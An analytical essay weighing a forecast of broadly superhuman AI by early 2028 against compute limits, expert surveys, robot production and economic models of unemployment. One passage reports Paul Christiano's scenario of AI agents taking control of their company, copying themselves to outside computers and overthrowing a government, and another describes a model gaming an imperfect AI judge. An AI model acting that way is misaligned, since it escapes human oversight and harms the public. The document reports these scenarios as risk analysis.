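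The February date is the least convincing. The model produces thousands of possible histories, and the group threw out those in which AI wasn't speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so few histories were left, and they may have been unusual in other ways. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues admit that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

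All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Large changes are reasonable when the evidence is surprising, but they also suggest that next year's evidence could push the dates much later.

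The group's 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 is the estimate that matters most for Lin's forecast. It is less well supported than the forecast for AI research, because the simple methods stop at the superhuman AI researcher and the group relies on its larger model for what happens afterwards. If that researcher arrived in September 2027, it would have less than four months to match the top experts in virtually all other mental work by the end of the year, or about six months to meet the March 2028 deadline implied by Lin's 1.3 years.

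## What could make it take much longer?

Even if AI becomes the world's best AI researcher in 2027, it might take years to become the best lawyer or film director. Tadepalli raised this doubt on 22 November 2026.

### From AI research to every other field

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. METR's study measured how far AI is speeding up AI research.
2. To beat the top experts in other fields, AI may also need things that AI research doesn't produce, such as data on how those experts work and clear measures of success.
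3. So the study is evidence that a superhuman AI researcher is coming, but not that AI will soon beat experts everywhere.

Tadepalli finds the second premise plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a side. The argument still weakens the case for Lin's date, because someone who already expected the step from AI research to other fields to take ten years has no reason to change their mind after METR's study.

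The best reply comes from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that improvements in how AI learns tend to be general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented to translate text but is also good at generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and people now use them in many other fields.

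Patel also paid for a study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, worked on the study, which compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. If that's right, a superhuman AI researcher could do much of the work of improving data without knowing anything about law or film. But filtering can't add what nobody wrote down, which probably includes much of what a good director or negotiator knows.

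Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that an AI trained entirely in a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it. Even if he is right, such an AI might be excellent at hacking and engineering but still make dull films. It would then be dangerous without being broadly superhuman in Lin's sense.

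Patel's reply is also consistent with a later date than Lin's. Patel imagines that AI will first become very good at AI research, and that a single year will then bring as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Only after that year would AI be on track to become better than people at everything.

### Why mathematics improves faster than filmmaking

AI learns fastest when a computer can check its answers. To train a model to write code, a company gives it a problem, lets it try many times and runs each attempt through automatic tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. Mathematics can work the same way, because software can check every step of a formal proof. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems.

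Films have no such test. Suppose a company trains a model by having it make 100,000 two-minute scenes, and pays three people to rate each one. The raters would spend 10,000 hours watching, about five years of full-time work for one person. The same number of two-hour films would take 300 years.

The company could instead train another AI to imitate the raters. But this judge will make mistakes, and over thousands of attempts the filmmaking model will probably find them. If the judge slightly overrates sad endings, the model may learn to give every film a sad ending.

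Patel discusses a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote on X that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that AI research has plenty of good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. That is a good answer for AI research but a less convincing one for filmmaking, since a model could do well on all these measures and still have poor taste.

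In late 2026, AI was still much worse at ordinary work than its mathematical ability would suggest. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes a test from 17 November in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models were given real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and the models may have only just missed its standard. But that standard is presumably well below the level of the best analyst in the world, which Lin expects AI to match in little more than a year.

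Filmmaking, one of Lin's own examples, seems to be lagging too. Patel, a podcaster, says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". This is one customer's opinion, not a formal test, though he has reason to want an AI editor. Editing a podcast is far easier than directing a feature film, but it still requires finding the best moments in hours of conversation and learning over time what the host likes. Patel has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities that people have.

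The data a model could learn film editing from is also limited. Finished films are easy to find, but studios rarely publish the footage editors discarded or their reasons for discarding it. Video sites get quick feedback by tracking when people stop watching, but a model trained on that would learn to hold people's attention, which is only part of making a good film.

In politics, another of Lin's examples, AI could get good at writing messages fairly soon, because a campaign can show two versions of an advertisement to thousands of people and find out within days which one they prefer. It is much harder to learn which overall strategy wins. Nobody can rerun an election with a different strategy to see what would have changed, and the United States has held only 60 presidential elections, fewer than the number of results a model can get in a minute when it is learning to code.

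But human strategists have had the same few elections to learn from, so even the best of them may not be very good, and Lin's definition only requires AI to match them. Although it would be hard to prove, AI might reach Lin's standard in politics sooner than in filmmaking, where the best people have had far more practice and their results are easier to see.

### How much of the acceleration came from extra chips?

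A superhuman AI researcher could also arrive later than METR's study suggests. If AI makes researchers faster, a sensible company will give them more computing power for experiments so that testing keeps up with their ideas. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power for *training*, so some of the progress METR credited to AI may have come from extra computing power for experiments.

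Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works out how much, using a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as fast and the company gives them four times as much compute, the faster researchers multiply progress by 2.14 (4^0.55) and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.87 (4^0.45), so progress is four times as fast. Based on those exponents, the researchers' speed accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration and compute for 45 percent. METR guessed that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to compute.

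Extra compute also changes how much faster the researchers must have become. The table shows what Greenblatt's formula gives when algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which is the middle of Cotra's range for the speedup needed to double the overall pace of progress.

| Growth of experimental compute | How much faster researchers must be |
|---|---|
| On its old trend | 5.3 times |
| Twice the trend level | 3.0 times |
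| In proportion to researchers' speed | 2.5 times |

These figures leave out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise them all. But the help AI must be giving would be about half as large if compute grew along with it.

Tadepalli thinks the higher estimates of researchers' speed are implausible anyway. The earlier article had used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result, which in Greenblatt's formula is worth as much as having 11 times the compute. If the speed-up were real, Anthropic would be better off losing 91 percent of its experimental compute, or firing 98 percent of its researchers, than giving up frontier AI. The second figure assumes that it would take 49 times as many people to match a staff that worked seven times as fast. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. The way companies ask the question may also inflate the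 answers, since someone willing to report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100 percent more productive".

OpenAI has asked its researchers about trades like these. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answers leave out the help it gave researchers.

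A small experiment suggests larger gains, at least on some tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over having no AI could be much larger. But the task had a single number to improve, which is the kind of work AI does best.

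Google's recovery is another reason for doubt. Its Gemini models closed much of the gap with competitors' public models within about six months. If AI's help with research determined which company leads, the companies with the best unreleased models should have widened their lead. Tadepalli concedes that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind.

The best reply to the compute argument is that extra chips cost money and have other uses. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running AI models is growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them. A company that gives its researchers more chips therefore has fewer for paying customers, so Anthropic may have increased experimental compute by less than Tadepalli assumes. If its researchers became five times as fast but got only 1.6 times as much compute relative to trend, AI would deserve about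 80 percent of the credit it shares with compute.

Which explanation is right matters because better AI can help build the next model within months, whereas chip factories take years to build. A company can move chips from customers to researchers, but only until there are none left to move. Even some people who expect AI to improve very soon think compute is an important limit. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, AI Futures Project, 2026) estimate that moving computing power away from research on new capabilities, with a cap of 15 percent, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

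### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AI is more likely than not to take until 2040 or later to automate all work. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. The argument is roughly:

1. For AI to surpass every human expert within a few years, better software would have to speed up AI research enormously, without much growth in chips or real-world data.
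2. The evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen.
3. So it will probably take longer.

Researchers call the process in the first premise a software-only singularity, meaning recursive self-improvement on a roughly fixed supply of chips. The improvements have to continue through many factors of ten before they run out. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace. Even if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, most of that acceleration has yet to happen.

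Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and the weaknesses of today's AI, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, would soon disappear.

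If Kokotajlo is right about that weakness, the problems with filmmaking and politics shrink too, because an AI that learned as much as a person does from a single film or election wouldn't need millions of them. But his answer partly assumes that AI will keep accelerating for long enough to learn efficiently, which Erdil doubts. Nobody knows whether improvements will run out before then.

Erdil's date for full automation isn't directly comparable with Lin's date, because full automation includes physical work, for which companies would also need vast numbers of robots. AI could be broadly superhuman years before then. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

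Erdil has also moved his estimates much earlier. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, argued that AGI was another three decades away. His median of 2040 for full automation is about 15 years earlier than that, although AGI and full automation may not be the same thing. So the evidence of the past year and a half has surprised even one of the best-known sceptics.

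### Chips, electricity and money

If better software isn't enough, progress depends on how fast companies can add computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Supply can also jump suddenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a single quarter, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses.

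Raw computing power understates what the newest chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The extra capacity would help a company run more copies of an AI researcher, but it might help less with experiments that train new models.

The leading companies have so far increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of it, but their share can't keep growing forever. Suppose a company has a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadruples its own each year while the world's total grows 2.6 times. It would have 36 percent after three years and 86 percent after five, and soon afterwards it would have to slow to the world's pace. It could avoid slowing down only if the world built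 chips and data centres faster, but Epoch AI notes that spending on them is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Electricity sets a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Starting from one gigawatt, nine more doublings would take seven and a half years and produce a data centre that used about as much electricity as the whole United States does now. The trend has to slow well before then.

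Money is less likely to run out soon. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $35 billion of it pays for Google's chips, and Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 8.5 percent interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks this promise, and 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, which should make the next loans easier to get.

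Broadcom makes money when AI companies buy more chips, so if demand for AI collapsed, it could lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders at the same time. It might then be unwilling to back another loan.

None of these limits is likely to matter much before Lin's deadline. Lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion for Anthropic's chips by the summer of 2027, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. But if AI isn't broadly superhuman by the time growth in computing power slows, getting there could take much longer.

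## How does Lin's date compare with other forecasts?

Lin's date is early, but it wasn't an outlier in November 2026. Within two weeks of the interview, several well-known people in AI published forecasts that roughly fit it. However, the experts and forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute polled in the spring put a similar milestone around 2050.

In the table, Shane Legg's estimate comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Demis Hassabis's comes from the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

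| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Year or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao Lin | 15 November | Broadly superhuman AI | In about 1.3 years |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | About one in three within a year |
| Shane Legg | 25 November | Minimal AGI | Over 50 percent before 2028, provisionally 65 percent |
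| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | October | AGI | In two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November | Automation of all work | Median of 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
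| Panel's experts | April–May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Several of the November forecasts are based on the same news, so they support each other less than independent forecasts would. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, Patel was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, and Christiano cited both.

### Christiano's one-in-three chance

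Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but he gave his forecast as a private citizen. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He meant AI much better than people at almost everything, which is more than Lin's definition requires, and his year ends more than three months before Lin's 1.3 years do. So if companies don't slow down, Christiano should give Lin's forecast at least a one-in-three chance of coming true, and perhaps close to 50%.

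His scenario starts inside an AI company that has automated much of its own research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how a swarm of the company's AI agents then gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano explained why a government might struggle to stop this. The AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If officials then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI had caused the crisis or the government was abusing its power.

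Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers race ahead. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" in Toronto, but that figure also covered collateral damage. Christiano also compared the outcome of the fastest possible development to a coin flip. These numbers are roughly consistent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a 50 percent chance of takeover after that give a risk of about 17 percent.

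*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind because of METR's study and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Both concern work with checkable answers. This limitation matters less for Christiano's forecast than for Lin's, which also covers filmmaking.

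Much of what Christiano says is also about urgency. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that people urgently need to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. Someone could agree and still think it will probably take more than a year, as Christiano himself does if his one-in-three estimate is taken literally.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

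The panel is a three-year project that began in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute also asks members of the public the same questions.

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that some got the title by being highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, although most qualified in another way. Earlier research found that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, but that research covered geopolitics, not AI.

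Panelists take the surveys fairly seriously. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Lin's reasoning may be just as careful, but the press reports don't include any of it.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, an AI system had to:

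- be on sale
- outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job
- cost no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

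The year 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Multiplying the medians together gives, roughly, a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall chance passes 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

Questions about what a panel will agree on can also confuse people. Someone who expects 30 percent of panelists to say that AI has advanced rapidly isn't giving a 30 percent chance of rapid advance. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of an error with this kind of question, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question is less likely to cause this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

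A bigger worry is that the panel's forecasts went out of date very fast. When the survey opened, the best AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The panel also answered before AI's autumn breakthroughs in mathematics and before METR's study, so its next forecast may well give an earlier date for AGI.

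It might not be much earlier, though. In the same survey, the institute repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity. The average forecast of the experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose only from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

Some of the differences in the table come from definitions. Legg gives a higher probability than the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for the same deadline, but his Minimal AGI only has to match a typical person, so the two forecasts may not disagree. Hassabis's date is a year or two later than Lin's. If he means an AI that could discover general relativity, he could easily agree with Lin about when AI will match the best film directors. If he means something easier, he is less optimistic than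 Lin about how fast AI will improve.

Differences in definition don't explain the gap between Lin's date and the panel's. Beating a 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching the best expert in the world, so the panel's date should be earlier than Lin's. The conditions about price and availability, or a single occupation that is hard to automate, could delay it by a few years, but probably not by more than twenty years. A footnote in the institute's article makes the gap slightly less strange by defining the milestone as *top* human performance on most non-physical tasks, which is closer to Lin's definition.

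Erdil is the sceptic in his debate with Kokotajlo, yet he gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The panel's experts give about the same chance that AI will reach an easier milestone by 2039.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel writes that both think the difference between 20 percent and something over 50 percent is not huge, and that either number is high enough for the world to need a plan. Comparing medians exaggerates disagreements like this one. Suppose two people agree that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 if AI research speeds up enough, and otherwise around 2040. One gives the speed-up a 55 percent chance and the other 45 percent. Their medians are about 12 years apart, although they differ by only 10 percentage points on the chance of a speed-up.

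### What Lin's colleagues expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public what they expected from AI. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that they expected very different things by 2030:

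| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91 percent | 39 percent |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of the respondent's current work | Over half | 5 percent of workers |
| Average share of the respondent's working time that AI could cover | 75 percent | 28 percent of working time |

Different experiences with AI may explain part of the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of US adults said it cut the time needed for suitable tasks to a quarter or less. Anthropic's staff have access to better models and probably know how to use them better, but they may also have jobs that AI happens to be good at.

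Lin seems more bullish than many of these colleagues. If AI matches the best expert in almost every field by March 2028, it should be able to do most of the work at Anthropic by then, since the company mainly does research, software and other office work. Yet a large minority of the staff don't expect AI to be able to do 80 percent of their work even by 2030. Some of them may think their jobs require a human for other reasons, such as being accountable for decisions. The survey also predates METR's study, so some staff may have changed their minds since.

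### Forecasts that were too early

Anthropic made a similar forecast earlier than Lin, telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, tried to define it precisely, and put its chance of coming true at about 6 percent.

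The deadline hasn't quite passed, and AI has arguably met the standard in mathematics. But AI is unlikely to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines within a few months, because current models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In early 2025, the milestone was forecast to be about two years away. Lin's forecast puts a similar milestone 1.3 years away, so it has moved only about eight months closer in twenty months.

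Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also too early about code. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By May 2026, eight months after his later deadline, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, and the share at most other companies was presumably much lower. Still, Claude had written only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so ignoring Amodei's forecast would have been a bigger mistake than believing it.

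Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that when the heads of AI companies say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. Applied to Lin, who works for one of these companies but doesn't head it, the rule extends 1.3 years to as much as 3.9 and gives a date between March 2028 and the autumn of 2030. This rule of thumb is based on a period of only 18 months, and nobody knows whether it works for longer forecasts.

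The scenario *AI 2027* predicted some developments too early and others too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it predicted a score of 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about four months too early. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning around $65 billion.

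*AI 2027* has a title that makes the date sound more certain than its authors thought it was. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team saw the scenario's date as close to the single most likely year. Someone can believe that and still think superhuman AI will probably come later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* shows that one author did, with a median of 2031 when the scenario came out.

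### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd did little better, giving it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

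Todd also joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and was more optimistic than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed that by July.

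Some forecasts were too high. In a separate survey about 2025, respondents predicted that AI would end the year at 88 percent on the same coding test that *AI 2027* had got wrong, but it reached 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of such misses. It adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast the highest test scores, so a disappointing score counts more against their views than against those of others.

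Specialists' forecasts can shift by several years within twelve months, which is a reason not to put much confidence in any particular date. One *AI 2027* author had a median of 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

The forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities predicted its economic effects much more accurately. Most of them expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by autumn 2026, and Todd thinks they were right.

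## Why does Lin expect almost everyone to become unemployable?

Lin expects AI to take nearly everyone's current job and, some time after they move to a different occupation, to take that one too. They would then be "completely unemployable", supported by the state and with no hope of finding work again. In the passage that GOLIKEHELLMACHINE quotes, Lin calls this the most predictable effect of AI and thinks it "very likely" for pretty much all humans on Earth.

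Lin thinks that eventually no employer will pay a living wage for anything a person can do. This is a much stronger claim than a forecast of high unemployment like that of a recession, when employers stop hiring for a while and most of the jobs later come back. For Lin to be right, machines have to be able to do almost all work, including physical work, for less than it costs a person to live, and customers and governments have to let them.

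### Why people might not find new jobs

A blogger with more than twenty years in training and operations argues on GOLIKEHELLMACHINE that Lin confuses jobs with work. Typing pools and telephone switchboards disappeared, but people kept working, and better mousetraps haven't put exterminators out of business. The blogger also accuses Lin of ignoring the people who clean Anthropic's offices and maintain its lifts. That is partly unfair, since Lin says replacing physical workers will take new robots and a lot of time.

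History supports the blogger, because people who lost their jobs to machines have usually found others. But they moved to work that machines couldn't do, and Lin is describing machines that can do almost everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why new kinds of job might not help. It breaks all work down into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. New technology creates new jobs, but these only combine the old tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, was new a few years ago, but it consists of things people could already do: deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do every small task, it can do a new job as soon as somebody invents it.

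Today's AI can't do every small task, so people are still employed to do the rest. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class. In the same interview series, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects the "last mile" of human labour to resist automation, and Google's James Manyika says tasks are much easier to automate than whole jobs. For example, an AI might draft a contract in a minute, but a lawyer still has to find out what the client is really worried about. These are good reasons to expect slow change with current models, but broadly superhuman AI would by definition be at least as good as the best lawyer at both. Edwards also accepts, according to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, that the balance between the jobs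 AI destroys and the jobs it creates is deeply uncertain.

The occupation that people move to "briefly" would probably be a physical one, because AI could take most office work long before robots can do jobs like plumbing. Plumbers and cleaners would also suffer, because their pay would fall if millions of former office workers applied for the same jobs, even before robots could do them.

### How many robots would it take?

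Lin thinks the supply of robots will limit how quickly people become unemployable, because companies would have to improve robots and then manufacture billions of them.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies make now. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different counts for the first half of 2026. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) add two more.

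| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone |
| A Chinese industry committee | More than 40,000 from China, or 97 percent of the world total |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest. The organisations may disagree about what counts as a humanoid, and Chinese industry bodies have a reason to prefer big numbers. But shipments are clearly growing very fast. Counterpoint estimates that they rose close to 300 percent from a year earlier, and IDC estimates 432 percent.

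A shipped robot hasn't necessarily replaced a worker. Tao and Zhang report the committee's claim that the industry has moved past small trials into routine use. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the same figure of 40,000 but describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines.

Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid robot shipments for the whole of 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). The next table shows when the world would have made a billion robots, counting from 2026 and assuming none wear out.

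| Robots made in 2026 | Growth in yearly output | Total passes one billion in |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Doubles every year | 2040, the fifteenth year |
| 80,000 | Doubles every year | 2039, the fourteenth year |
| 50,000 | Quadruples every year | 2033, the eighth year |

The growth rate matters much more than the disagreement about how many robots exist today, since starting with 80,000 shortens the timeline by only a year. Counterpoint found roughly a quadrupling over the past year, but it's much easier to quadruple output from a few thousand robots than from a hundred million. In both the first and the last row, factories would make about 819 million robots in the final year, around nine times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.

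A billion robots might be enough to do everyone's work. If each worked 150 hours a week at a person's speed, together they would do as much as 3.75 billion people working 40 hours, which is roughly the number of people in the world who have jobs. Today's robots are far from capable of this. But many physical jobs don't need a humanoid robot (a self-driving lorry, for example, doesn't need a robot driver), and superhuman AI could presumably help to design better factories. So robots could plausibly replace most physical workers in the 2030s or 2040s, but not in 2027.

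### Comparative advantage

People could still have work even if machines become better than them at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, someone who is worse at every task can still gain by doing the task at which they are least worse. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison in which AI is to people as people are to ants. Even a far superior being can't do everything at once, so it might benefit from trading with the ants.

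Suppose an hour of a machine's time is worth $100 in research. In that hour the machine could instead bake 10 loaves of bread. Nobody will use it for baking unless the 10 loaves sell for at least $100, so a loaf costs $10. A person who bakes a tenth as fast as the machine, at one loaf an hour, still earns $10 an hour (ignoring the cost of flour and ovens).

Now suppose companies build so many machines that an hour of machine time rents for $1. The machine still bakes 10 loaves an hour, so a loaf costs 10 cents, and the person's hour is worth 10 cents too, even though the person is just as good at baking as before. Comparative advantage still means there is something useful for the person to do, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay much for it. If the law sets a minimum wage above 10 cents, the person has no job.

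The baker isn't necessarily poorer, though, because an hour's work still buys one loaf. But the baker can afford less of anything that machines can't make cheaper, such as land. If a room still costs $10 a night, the baker now has to work 100 hours to pay for it instead of one. So whether people become unemployable in Lin's sense depends partly on how much of the cost of living comes from things that stay scarce.

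### What economists' models predict

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out a general version of the bread example. Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing without limit. A worker whose skill machines have learned then earns:

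wage = A × CEU

Here CEU is the amount of computing power needed to do the worker's job, and A is what a unit of computing power can produce. The baker's CEU is a tenth of a machine-hour, so the wage is $10 when a machine-hour is worth $100 and 10 cents when it's worth $1.

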